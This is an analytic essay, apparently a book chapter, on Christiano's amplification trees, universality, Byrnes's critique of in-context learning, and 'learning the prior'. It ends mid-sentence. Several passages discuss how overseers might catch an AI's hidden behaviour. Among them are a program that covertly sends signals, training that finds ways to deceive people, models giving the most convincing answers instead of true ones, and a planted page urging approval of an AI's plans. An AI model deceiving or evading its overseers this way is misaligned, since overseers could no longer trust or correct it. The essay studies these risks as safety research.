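Even if you know what a part of a program is for, it may also do something else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. It is easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but much harder to test that it does nothing else. Christiano's answer in 2018 was to use a more capable overseer with some access to the program's internal reasoning. In a series of posts in 2019, he tried to define how much such an overseer would need to know, and he called the property universality.

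Let C be any computation, such as the program that the workers are running. Let A[C] be a system that answers questions and is allowed to examine C. A tree could play this role. Roughly, A is universal if A[C] is always at least as well informed as C. Christiano makes this more precise by taking the point of view of an observer, whose expectations are E. Let E₁ be the beliefs that A[C] gives when asked, and E₂ the beliefs that somebody could reasonably attribute to C. For any bounded quantity X, and any suitably simple information Φ about the two sets of beliefs, he requires that

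E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

This means that the observer's best guess about X is always whatever the observer expects A[C] to believe. If A[C] puts the chance of a hidden phone signal at 90%, and C's beliefs imply 5%, the observer accepts 90%. The condition has to hold for every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C, because a program's answers might conceal relevant information. If C designs a computer with a working back door, for example, A[C] has to know about the back door.

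Universality would answer Yudkowsky's objection even if no single worker understood the program. The person in the Chinese Room still wouldn't know Chinese, but could ask what was on the dinner order before sending it and get an answer in English that took account of all the knowledge in the room.

Christiano had no proof that any tree satisfies this definition, and he left open what counts as a "reasonable" way of attributing beliefs. The definition depends on the observer, so a tree that is universal from Alice's point of view may not be universal from Bob's if Bob knows something that Alice and the tree don't. Christiano thought the safety of amplification largely depended on whether HCH is universal, and he expected it to need extra mechanisms. He was most worried about opaque heuristics, which predict well although nobody can say why.

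Examining only the finished program might not be enough. Training could search for ways to deceive people and leave behind a simple list of responses. The list would contain no plan for an overseer to find, so the overseer would have to understand the training as well.

### Harmful goals inside the tree

The tree itself could produce a harmful search even if nobody wrote one. Some messages are better than others at persuading workers to pass them on, and those messages will spread. Christiano thought that in a tree as large as HCH, with perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ people, this selection could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. The messages that spread might eventually behave like an agent with its own aims.

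As a defence, he proposes that the tree check its own work. A filter searches for the best argument that something is wrong with the record of a computation, then decides whether the record should count as suspect given that argument. It does this three times and takes the majority verdict. If the verdict is "suspect", the system returns a blank instead of the answer. The workers who do the checking get their own answers through the same filter.

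Suppose any computation has a chance ε of going bad, and a check takes k times as much work as the computation it examines. Each check then has a chance of about kε of going bad. Two of the three checks have to fail for a bad result to get through, so the chance of that is roughly k²ε², ignoring a small constant. If ε is one in a million and k is 100, the filter reduces the risk from one in a million to about one in a hundred million.

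This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful when the workers are copies of one person. A message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, so running the check three times won't help. Christiano hoped to reduce this danger by limiting workers to a small range of inputs that they could handle safely.

The checkers would also have to understand something that the original workers couldn't. In the 2018 comments, Christiano partly explained why they might be able to. To subvert the tree deliberately, a program has to work out how, and the tree can try to follow that reasoning. He expected the searches needed to follow it to be easier than the search that produced the program, so that checking wouldn't lead to an endless series of equally hard problems. This is plausible if the tree can break the program's reasoning into small pieces, but he and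 Yudkowsky already disagreed about whether it can do that for difficult reasoning.

### The experiment

Christiano suggested settling the matter by experiment. He wanted Yudkowsky to say more exactly what he expected to fail, so that they could find simple tasks on which their predictions differed. They couldn't test Hessian-free optimisation itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

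A commenter under the post predicted that, with moderate training, people could probably learn to break up a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation in a way that looked fair, meaning that they weren't acting as transistors in a program they didn't understand. The commenter thought good demonstrations might be possible within one or two years. For hard tasks, ordinary people would stand in for parts of the tree and write out the detailed reasoning for any part that somebody challenged.

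Two years later, the demonstrations hadn't appeared. The forecaster reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which were easier than Hessian-free optimisation but raised much the same difficulties. The forecaster said progress had been much slower than hoped and invited a reader who had asked about it to check again in a year.

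## The objection that notes cannot replace a changed mind

Yudkowsky worries about what a tree might do with a skill that none of its workers understands. Byrnes doubts that a reader who never changes could build up such a skill from notes at all. He made this argument in March 2026, in response to people who expected language models to learn on the job once they had enough room for notes. He wasn't writing about trees of workers, but a model that returns to its own notes is in much the same position as a worker who takes over from another.

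### Learning that changes the learner

Byrnes's examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain and programs such as the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. The network starts with random weights and plays badly. It gets no examples of good play, but after enough updates it plays well. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so later discoveries build on earlier ones.

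He thinks people often confuse this with keeping track of information. A fifteen-year-old doesn't become a thirty-five-year-old world expert by getting a better notebook, and no text in its context would turn GPT-2, a 2019 language model, into GPT-5.

Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could even imitate such learning. Suppose developers train a language-model-style network to predict the Atari program's moves in the game Breakout while the program improves over a million steps. They then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving for another ten million moves and find better strategies than any it saw. To do that, it would have to calculate, with fixed weights, what millions of updates would have done to a different network, and he argues that the only practical way to find that out is to run the updates.

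As counterexamples, some commenters cited experiments in which a network trained on another program's record of learning seemed to learn new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes wanted to see the network beat the best score in the record it had trained on. One commenter thought a graph showed this, then agreed that it didn't, because the network had probably seen much more of the other program's play than the graph covered. Byrnes compared the network to someone who beats a video game boss in five minutes after watching a friend take an hour to do it, and who has learned how to beat that boss but not how to learn.

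A tree avoids this part of the objection because its workers actually run the updates, so no network has to discover a learning procedure by imitation. Byrnes concedes this in his "trivial sense". His objection therefore applies mainly to a more attractive kind of tree, in which workers gain new abilities by reading notes that contain explanations and worked examples.

### A textbook for a reader who has never met a matrix

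Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of tables of numbers called matrices) and nothing that depends on it. Somebody then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. He asks whether the model could answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and take the ideas further. He strongly predicts that it couldn't.

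His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A typical textbook sentence explains that performing a row operation on a matrix M gives the same result as multiplying M by an elementary matrix. A reader who has never heard of matrices or row operations gets nothing from this, and the explanations of those words contain more unfamiliar words. A human student has the same trouble in her first week, but her brain changes as she works. When she rereads the sentence a few weeks later, she half understands it and can use it to understand a bit more. The model's weights stay the same, so it reads the page "with fresh eyes" every time. It reads its own notes the same way, and any that use concepts it lacks are as unreadable to it as the textbook was.

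Byrnes thinks better notes wouldn't help. He expects the model to fail just as badly with the working papers of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the nineteenth century. Even if the student could send her own notes back to herself before she began, she would still need weeks of study. This is uncomfortably close to the situation in a tree, where every worker is like that earlier self, starting with notes it has just received.

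Byrnes said that nobody had run this experiment, though *Introducing talkie* describes a similar one, in which a model trained on text from before 1931 was given Python functions in its context to learn from. His own evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models are more likely to fail in peculiar private codebases whose complications appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but they also fit a milder one, that models use what is in their weights more efficiently and reliably than what is in their context.

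A commenter objected that a system which keeps recording new facts and using them is surely learning, even if it stores them in a database. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, gets a database with the useful knowledge of a thousand textbooks. Grog is asked to invent a cheaper solid-state lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. He looks up a safety rule about the energy of pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a beam diameter is, and the other entries are no easier. Lidar engineers also keep a manual of these safety rules within reach, but they spent years learning optics first.

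The commenter replied that textbooks are rarely lists of facts, since good ones explain how things connect. This is a fair point against Byrnes's description of the database, but the connections don't help Grog until he understands some of the things they connect. Another commenter distinguished between having a library and going through it. This commenter found that Claude became much worse when it stopped reading book-length documents from start to end and only had them available to consult. A reader who goes through the whole library in one very large context might therefore do better than Grog with his database. Byrnes doubts this because of how the network reads.

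### Concepts stacked on concepts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it makes one forward pass, in which the text goes through a fixed stack of layers. The first layer starts from the bare text, and each later layer works on the results of the layers below it, so an earlier layer can't use what a later one works out.

This limits how many sequential steps the model can take in a single pass. It can work on many things in parallel, but Byrnes argues that some have to come in order. No layer can make progress on eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) until an earlier layer has worked out matrix multiplication, which requires some idea of a matrix.

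Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs three of them to get from one new concept to the next. A stack of ten new concepts takes 30 layers, which leaves 70 for the question itself. A stack of 40 would take 120 layers, more than the model has. If the concepts had been in the training data, the model could have recognised the fortieth almost immediately. Another commenter made a similar point about learning procedures. In one pass, a model can imitate a number of gradient descent steps that is at most roughly proportional to its number of layers, however long the context is. That might be about a hundred steps, compared with the million that the Atari program took.

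The best reply came from a commenter named Alex, who said that models don't have to do all their thinking in one pass. Each token a model writes goes back into its first layer. If the top layers reach an insight about matrices, the model can write it down, and the first layer can start from that sentence on the next pass. With 10,000 tokens of written reasoning, a 100-layer model has up to a million layers of calculation in a row. "Reasoning" models are designed to work this way, which removes the limit on serial steps.

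Alex also thought the written insight could work rather like a change to the weights. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token that later passes can use. A well-written explanation of matrices would leave a useful result in the early layers, perhaps stored at the full stop that ends it. Every later pass could then use that result without working it out again. Alex concluded that, for the next pass, new weights and new stored results don't differ much in principle.

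Byrnes wasn't persuaded, because real textbooks presumably already contain the helpful sentence about matrices, so the model's reasoning just makes the textbook longer. At each token, the model still has only one pass to understand the relevant part of the extended textbook well enough to write something useful. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never seen any linear algebra.

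The stored results don't quite refute him. A result stored at layer 6 is available only to the layers above it, so a series of concepts that each depend on the one before still uses up layers. If the model writes an insight down, it can process it again from the first layer, but each token carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one holds at most about 17 bits, while the layer that produced it was working with thousands of numbers. The model can write more tokens, but then it must be able to interpret them when it reads them back.

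Alex accepted that Byrnes had found the right question, and admitted that current models would fail the linear algebra test. But he thought it hard to rule out a text that would work for some model in the near future. Textbook authors write for people. Developers could use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train a model to write for itself. It might learn to:

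- make analogies with things it already knows well;
- write several explanations of the same idea, so that later passes have a choice;
- notice when an explanation isn't working, and look for another.

This would be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra.

Neither Byrnes nor Alex has shown whether a text can replace a changed mind. Byrnes must show that no possible text would work, which is hard to do by pointing at existing textbooks. Alex needs only one text that works, but he doesn't have it. Because the size of the stack and the quality of the writing both matter, a reader might reasonably expect short stacks to succeed and very tall ones to fail.

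Another participant in the discussion found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing but suggested that engineers could connect the top layer directly to the bottom layer of the next pass, so that information wouldn't have to be reduced to a token. The frozen weights would still contain nothing about matrices, but perhaps they wouldn't need to, because they would hold the rule for learning while the network's changing activity stored what it had learned.

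A tree divides the labour in the same way: the workers are the fixed rule and the notes are the changing state. If the notes are a table of weights, the workers can remain as ignorant as Grog, but then Yudkowsky's objection applies in full. If the notes are meant to let workers supervise what the tree has learned, at least some workers must be able to understand them.

### How many new concepts does work require?

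Alex had another reply, which doesn't depend on the structure of the network. Most work, even most AI research, may need very few new concepts. In training, a model learns the well-developed ideas of computer science, statistics and machine learning. It could make a lot of progress by combining them, without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

Byrnes partly agrees. When another commenter mentioned models that complete eight-hour programming jobs, Byrnes replied that this needn't involve any learning. A model may have been trained on two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read, day and night. Someone who had read that much could do the job by recombining what they already knew, just as anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits without having seen it happen.

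*What are the real problems of continual learning?* also distinguishes learning a field from producing results in it. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Models are weakest at this cumulative learning. But the essay adds that a model may still have new insights in a domain it learns inefficiently, as models recently appeared to do.

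This reply is strongest when a tree's workers are models that already know the subject, and weaker when the tree is meant to learn a language that was absent from their training.

### The saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had reached a similar view from using models at work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines a teacher who gives each saxophone student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for a third student. Patel says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

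He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, and rated models five out of ten for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. They could improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

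Summaries preserved only some of this. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the improvement. A better note might have prevented that. Learning the saxophone is a harder case because the teacher's written instructions may leave nothing out and still not be enough. The student has to blow, listen and adjust many times, and the adjusting changes her.

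The comparison is a little unfair to trees, because every student has to play the whole piece. Handbell ringers divide a tune so that each person plays only a couple of notes, and a beginner can quickly learn to ring one bell on cue. But nobody knows how to divide a saxophone solo that way, and the ringers still need to rehearse together.

### Whether a longer context would be enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the opposing view when Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said learning in context is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought this and what models learn in training might together be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't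 sure. Anthropic was also working on models that learn continually, and he thought there was a good chance it would succeed within a year or two.

Programming was his main example. A new employee may take six months to understand a company's codebase, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel suspected that programming was unusual, because the codebase acts as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei took the example as evidence that text can sometimes contain everything an employee would have learned. They may both be right. A codebase contains a lot of company-specific detail, but it mostly uses ideas that every programmer knows and the model has already learned.

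Patel also mentioned reports that models get worse when their contexts become very long. Amodei regarded this as an engineering problem, caused partly by developers training models on shorter contexts than they offer to users. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how far notes could go with a context of a million tokens. If each job needs half the context and adds 1000 tokens of memories, a model that does ten jobs a day can run for 50 days before it runs out of room. The essay predicts that developers will have a new model ready by then. But it distinguishes giving a model the right information from making it more intelligent, and predicts real gains in intelligence only from the next model.

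*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that machines may not need to learn as brains do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Long contexts and good ways of searching notes might be enough for any practical purpose, without changes to the weights. The essay also gives reasons to doubt this, including the limits that computing power and memory put on context size.

A longer context would let a model keep every remark Patel had ever made about his editors' work. It would help much less with many unfamiliar concepts that build on one another, because the number of layers stays the same when the context grows. Amodei's comparison of a long context to days of human learning therefore doesn't really answer Byrnes, since Grog's problem wasn't a lack of textbooks.

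### People who learn during the day

Human workers change as they learn. A person who reads about matrices at nine in the morning can practise until noon and understand the same page differently in the afternoon. The argument about layers therefore doesn't apply to a tree of people, who can build each concept on the last until the day ends.

A very short life takes away most of this advantage. Byrnes says that people can't make much use of their ability to learn in sixty seconds, because forming a new concept usually takes far longer. He guesses that future models might match a group of human geniuses over one minute, though not over a century. Ought's workers have fifteen minutes, which is closer to a minute than to a century.

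Nobody in the discussion put the matter in the following terms, but their disagreement can be reconstructed as one about a condition:

**A tree can acquire a skill only if the skill divides into pieces, each of which the best possible text can teach a fresh worker within its lifespan.**

Christiano expects anything that people can formalise to meet this condition. Patel's saxophone example seems not to meet it. Byrnes and Alex disagree partly about what counts as a model's lifespan. Byrnes treats it as effectively one forward pass, because the weights that process the notes never change, while Alex treats it as the whole context, because what the model has already written can help it read the rest.

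Running a program by hand easily meets the condition, because anyone can learn in fifteen minutes to read a symbol and look up a rule. This is Byrnes's trivial sense again. The condition is demanding only if the workers must understand what the pieces mean, which they need to do to supervise how the tree uses the skill.

Suppose a subject is a chain of concepts, and a beginner needs four hours to learn each one well enough to go on to the next. A worker with a twelve-hour day gets to the third concept. Adding a million workers doesn't help, because they all start at the beginning and stop at the third. If better notes cut the time to one hour per concept, workers can get to the twelfth. But a worker who is supposed to discover the next concept also needs time to think and write an explanation. If that takes six hours, the worker has time to learn only six concepts first, so the tree can't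 get past the seventh. It can continue only by finding shorter explanations or by dividing the work so that no worker needs the whole chain.

Dividing the work is sometimes easy, even with Byrnes's sentence about row operations. Let M be a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the row operation swap them. The elementary matrix E has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and each row of E gives the amount of each row of M to take. The first row of the product EM is therefore none of (1, 2) and all of (3, 4), and the second is the reverse, so EM is M with its rows swapped. A worker who knew only arithmetic could learn to check this in a few minutes, and could check an eigenvector soon afterwards.

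It is harder to see how to divide up the task of recognising when to use these things. An engineer who wants to know how fast a bridge tends to shake has an eigenvector problem, but the question doesn't contain the word, and a worker who has only learned to check multiplications won't recognise it. The notes could include a rule about bridges and vibrations, but they would need other rules for populations, electrical circuits and web searches, and the next problem might resemble none of them. A mathematician recognises new cases because she understands what they have in common, and a beginner may need more than a day to gain that understanding.

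## The view that learning belongs in training, outside the tree

Byrnes's argument assumes that the workers' weights stay frozen while the notes accumulate. Developers could instead leave the learning to ordinary machine learning, and use the tree to decide what the training should aim for and whether to trust the result.

Amplification already works partly like this, because distillation gives the workers in each new round different weights. A question that needed a thousand workers in one round might need only one in the next. But distillation only copies what the tree can already do, so if the tree can't translate German, a model that imitates it can't either. More ambitious versions use training to acquire knowledge that the tree lacks.

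### When the parts are harder than the whole

Distilled models perform most of the tasks, so nobody has to run the full tree, and it doesn't matter how much compute that would take. But Christiano requires that learning all the sub-tasks not be much harder than learning the task itself. Otherwise, developers who train a model directly on the task, with no tree and no oversight, will succeed first.

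Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI safety, raised this problem in a 2018 discussion with Christiano. Machine learning could already produce good translators from pairs of sentences. A tree would split translation into questions about idioms, grammar and shades of meaning, and no model of the time could learn to answer those well enough to rebuild a translation from the answers. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction. Without it, he said, the problem would be nearly trivial, because the tree could do all the research needed to build a safe AI and then hand over to that AI.

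Present-day models can discuss grammar fairly well, so translation may no longer be a good example. Dai's other example, predicting a property of a molecule such as its solubility in water, holds up better. A network can learn to do this from a large table of measurements. If the people directing the tree know quantum mechanics, the obvious way to split the task is to simulate the molecule. The distilled model must then learn to answer questions like "What is the state of these electrons a tiny moment later?", which is much harder than guessing solubility from the molecule's shape. If the people directing the tree don't know quantum mechanics, inventing it becomes one of the sub-tasks.

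Christiano replied that the tree only has to find whatever pattern the directly trained network is using, and needn't do any quantum mechanics. That pattern might be an opaque heuristic, though, and then someone would need a separate argument that it was safe to use a rule that just happens to work.

Dai asked why the tree should look for such patterns at all, since developers would then have to worry about opaque rules both inside the tree and in distillation. He suggested that the overseer (the tree, or the person directing it) train auxiliary models instead. In each round, it would train a solubility network on the measurements and examine the network with whatever tests and inspection tools were available. In the next round, a worker who needed the solubility of molecule #7 could query the network.

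Christiano thought things might end up like this, though he expected to find more natural ways of combining the two. He added that, for the overseer to judge an auxiliary model properly, the tree would probably have to be able to reproduce or check most of the model's implicit thinking, which takes away some of the convenience.

A laboratory can do much of the checking for solubility, but the problem is harder when nobody can check the answers, such as whether a plan will turn out badly in twenty years. A network trained on questions that people can check might keep giving true answers on questions they can't, or it might give the answers people would find most convincing. Both policies fit the training data equally well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains Christiano's worry that the second policy may be simpler, and that training may therefore favor it.

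### Borrowing human expectations

A learner's prior is what it expects before it sees any data. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the prior determines which one the learner favors. A neural network's prior is a by-product of its design and training method, and may favor small weights or whatever solution gradient descent finds first. In *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), Christiano proposed a way to replace it with something closer to what a thoughtful person would expect. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simpler version in 2021 and called it imitative generalization.

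If there were only a little data, a person could read all of it, learn the lessons and make the predictions without a network. If there were too many predictions to make, people could make a random sample of the predictions and train a network to imitate them. The network would then only have to handle more cases of the same kind, which networks do well. The problem is harder when there is too much data for anyone to read. For that case, Christiano proposes searching for a text, z, that contains what a person would have learned from the data.

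Let D be the data, made up of inputs x with known answers y. The search looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. Prior(z) is the probability that people give to z being true before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who takes z as true gives to the right answer. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so this is Bayes's rule for finding the most probable hypothesis, with human judgement supplying both parts. Nobody has to think about more than one data point at a time.

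If a learning step is written as s′ = U(s, e), the stored state s is z, and an outside optimiser carries out the update U. People, or the tree used in their place, only judge the states that the optimiser proposes.

Barnes's example is a collection of labelled dog photographs. People who don't know the breeds have to label a second collection. Every husky in the first collection happens to be on snow, while some in the second are on grass. A network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, which would work perfectly on the first collection but fail on the huskies on grass.

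Suppose there are 100 photographs in the first collection. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, three candidate texts might score like this:

| Text z | Prior(z) | Log prior | Chance given to each right label | Sum of logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 1 in 1000 | −6.9 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −22.0 |
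| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 1 in 1000 | −6.9 | 0.1 | −230.3 | −237.2 |

The text describing a short-legged husky is as plausible as the one describing a wolf-like husky until people try to label photographs with it. The snow text fits the photographs as well as the first text does, but people prefer the first because they find the snow text silly.

However, the prior is weaker than it looks. Snow is easy to spot, so people using the second text might give the right labels a chance of 0.95 instead of 0.9. The snow text would then score −16.6 and win. More data makes this worse, because the sum grows with every photograph while the prior stays the same size. The method may still work, because the search can find better texts. One candidate might explain that huskies look like wolves and that the ones in this collection were all photographed on snow. If people gave that text a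 prior of 1 in 5000 and used it just as successfully, it would score −13.6. Its readers would also know to ignore the snow when they saw a husky on grass.

In practice the search would try too many texts for people to judge each one. Barnes therefore trains one model to predict how plausible people would find a text, and another to predict how they would label a photograph if they believed it. Both need fresh human judgements as the search reaches new kinds of text. When the search finishes, people use the winning text to label a random sample from the second collection. A final network learns from this sample and labels the rest, so it doesn't have to infer from snowy photographs how to label huskies without snow.

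Barnes objects to the simpler method of rewarding a model for correct predictions and penalising it when its explanations sound fishy, because nothing ties those explanations to how the model actually reached its predictions. In her scheme, people make the predictions from the text, so the predictions depend on what it says.

The last step isn't completely safe either. A commenter imagined a final network that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a disastrous answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster, and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted this, and said that the method could guarantee good answers only on average and that catching failures too rare to appear in training would require other techniques.

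### A text too long for one reader

A few pages about dogs could never hold everything that a large network can learn. Christiano's example of a better z is a whole library of facts, rules of thumb and forecasting methods. No one could read it all before each prediction, which is why the tree is needed.

The workers in the tree answer the question "What should we predict about x, assuming that everything in z is true?" The first worker gets pointers to x and z and passes narrower questions to other workers, until one of them reads the relevant part of z. If x is a photograph of a dog with pointed ears, the workers can ignore the parts of z about tulips and tax law. Christiano also considered a debate in which two models argue about the prediction and quote short passages of z to a human judge, who needn't understand the rest.

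A library might be too long to store, so he suggested leaving z implicit and having a second model produce any part of it on request. In the crude version, the model receives a number i and returns the ith word, but he thought z was unlikely to work as one long string of words. He preferred to describe each complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of simpler ones still, until a person could read the result. The model would then have to unpack only one level at a time, much as a worker in the tree opens one message and finds pointers to others.

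Barnes argues that finding z is useful even if the tree can handle a library and could perhaps read D itself. Without z, the tree would have to go back through the whole dataset for every question or sub-question that depended on patterns in it. With a billion examples, that means a billion readings each time. Finding z means doing this work only once.

But the search for z has to be nearly as easy as ordinary training, or people won't use it. Gradient descent works because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, but it isn't obvious what a small change to a sentence would be. Christiano hoped that people could suggest hypotheses, or changes to existing ones, and that a model could learn to imitate their suggestions. The optimiser would then search over that model's weights, which are numbers, instead of trying sentences at random. He thought this was plausible but hadn't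 tested it.

### Can anyone judge a library?

Using a library is probably easier than deciding how likely it is to be true. A prediction may depend on only two or three pages, but Prior(z) covers the whole library. If z is a collection of statements, Prior(z) is most naturally the probability that all of them are true. A single contradiction among them makes this probability zero. Even without contradictions, a thousand independent statements that are each 99% certain have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of all being true.

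Real statements aren't independent, so somebody has to estimate how they depend on each other. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses an attempt at this by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. People can only weigh a few statements together, so Irving asked whether judgements about small groups could determine the probability of the whole set. He argued that statements produced by a generative model wouldn't each depend on only a few neighbours, as had been hoped, because such a model can move by tiny steps from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Every statement along the way is closely related to the ones beside it, so there is no natural boundary between groups.

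A four-sided die shows that small groups can mislead. Consider these two sets of claims about one roll:

- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4.
- It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3.

In both sets, each claim is true with probability one half, and any two are both true with probability one quarter. The probability that all three are true is one quarter in the first set and zero in the second. A judge who looked at the claims only in pairs could not tell the sets apart, so a dishonest debater could defend a set of claims that cannot all be true. Irving and Shah thought that progress would require understanding when such estimates fail, so that people could add suitable safety margins or be sure that a simple counterargument existed.

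Another worry, raised by one commenter, is that the search might produce a large z with hidden patterns that don't look much like human writing and that train the model reading them. Christiano replied that this wouldn't improve the score, because z is only meant to help a person predict, and the model is trained only to imitate that person's answers. This seems a good answer as long as the imitation is accurate. When the search finds a text on which the model and a real person disagree, it may exploit the difference until somebody collects new human judgements.

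The reply also doesn't cover ordinary persuasion. Suppose the winning guide to dogs has an extra page saying that people should always approve plans from a certain AI system. No photograph tests this page, so it doesn't affect the second part of the score. A careful judge would mark the guide down, since adding a claim can never make the guide as a whole more likely to be true. But people often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare one, so if the extra page made the guide sound wiser, the search would keep it.

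Barnes said in an interview that she and her colleagues had not thought of anything that seemed likely to work as it stood, although the general direction looked right.

### Documents turned into weights

Engineers have meanwhile made progress on the more modest problem of getting a document's contents into a model's weights so that the model no longer needs to read it. This doesn't give the model a human prior, but it could supply the part that Byrnes says is missing from a tree. Workers would write or approve the documents, the model would be trained on them, and later workers would start with that knowledge in their weights.

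Training on a document in the ordinary way teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model short encyclopedia passages and then asked it questions with the passages out of sight. The untrained model got 32.7% right, and training on each passage raised this only to 33.5%. When the model also wrote out some implications of the passage and trained on those, the score rose to 39.7%. Using reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing notes that improved its later answers raised the score to 47.0%. This supports Alex's suggestion that a model could learn to write for itself, although here training on the notes changes the model that reads them. As the model learned more passages one after another, it became worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

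*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* describes a training method meant to reduce forgetting. One copy of the model sees a worked demonstration and acts as the teacher. A second copy, the student, doesn't see the demonstration and learns to give similar answers. Because the student practises on its own attempts rather than on text from elsewhere, its weights should drift less. The student learned new tasks better than a model trained directly on the demonstrations, and lost less of what it already knew.

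*Doc-to-LoRA*, from February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document once and directly produces a correction to the model's weights, so each document doesn't need a new training job. The correction uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. A table of 4096 by 4096 weights has nearly 17 million entries, but a correction made by multiplying two thin tables, each eight numbers wide, needs only 65,536. In tests where one fact was buried in a large amount of irrelevant text, the corrected model recovered it almost perfectly, even when the document was more than four times as long as the model could normally read.

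But finding a hidden fact and answering questions about a short passage both test memory. Neither requires the model to build forty concepts on top of one another. These experiments show that text can change a model's weights usefully and quickly, but they give little evidence about whether a grammar or a mathematics textbook would make the model fluent.

### Back inside the weights

People who like the tree because everything in it is in writing will object that this gives up that advantage. *Doc-to-LoRA* turns a readable document into a correction made of 65,536 unreadable numbers, so a worker can't check whether the correction stores the document and nothing else. The same is true of Dai's solubility network.

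Part of the reply is that developers still have the document, so if somebody finds a mistake in it, they can throw away the correction and make another from a better text. They can't do this with something a model picked up in its original training. They can also question the model with and without the correction and look for changes that the document doesn't explain. This catches only the errors that somebody thinks to test for. For other errors, Christiano's condition still applies, so the tree has to be able to follow most of what the network is doing.

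Barnes considered making z a set of labelled network weights instead of a text, with labels such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". A person could then use the ear detector without knowing how it worked, just as a blind person could label photographs with the help of a trustworthy machine that detected ears, tails and fluffy coats. The search would have to find labels as well as weights, and the labels could be false. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do well on the first collection of photographs. Barnes hoped that people judging the prior would look at the connections and notice that snow alone set off the "husky" neuron.

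Christiano came to a similar view. In 2020 he had imagined a z much larger than any network, but he later wrote that it would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. Irving also thought z would probably end up being weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether the proposal then becomes a form of interpretability research, which examines the parts of a trained network to work out what it has learned. The tree would still be useful, since a large network has far too many labels for one person to check. But each worker would have to judge a label from a small piece of the network, and an error might only show up in how several pieces worked together.

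## Can the tree find out what to change after a mistake?

An error that only shows up when several pieces work together is hard to repair, because somebody has to work out which part of the computation caused it and should change. Researchers call this credit assignment, and neural networks have a standard method for it. In the 2018 discussion where Wei Dai raised the solubility example, he also asked what the equivalent was for meta-execution. Christiano and William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, each answered some of his questions, and their test case was translation.

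In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai suggested that a fluent translator may store her knowledge much as a neural network does, in a form she can use only when she sees whole sentences in context. Workers in meta-execution see fragments, so even an expert translator in the worker's role can't use most of what she knows. The only way Dai could think of for such workers to match the best machine translators was to do a neural network's arithmetic by hand, each acting as a "human transistor". Christiano replied that they could instead translate by some other method that worked better, and distillation would then train a model to copy that method. Dai asked whether he had one in mind.

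### Twenty words

In Christiano's outline, workers first turn the source text into a description of its meaning, then turn that description into text in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, they ask whether it is an idiom, whether a rule of grammar could have produced it, and where similar phrases occur in a database of sentences. To test a suggested meaning, they might ask what surprising things would follow from it.

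Dai wanted to see this done for a particular sentence. The one he supplied begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and continues "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's procedure, the first worker goes through every place where the sentence could divide in two. For each division, the worker asks:

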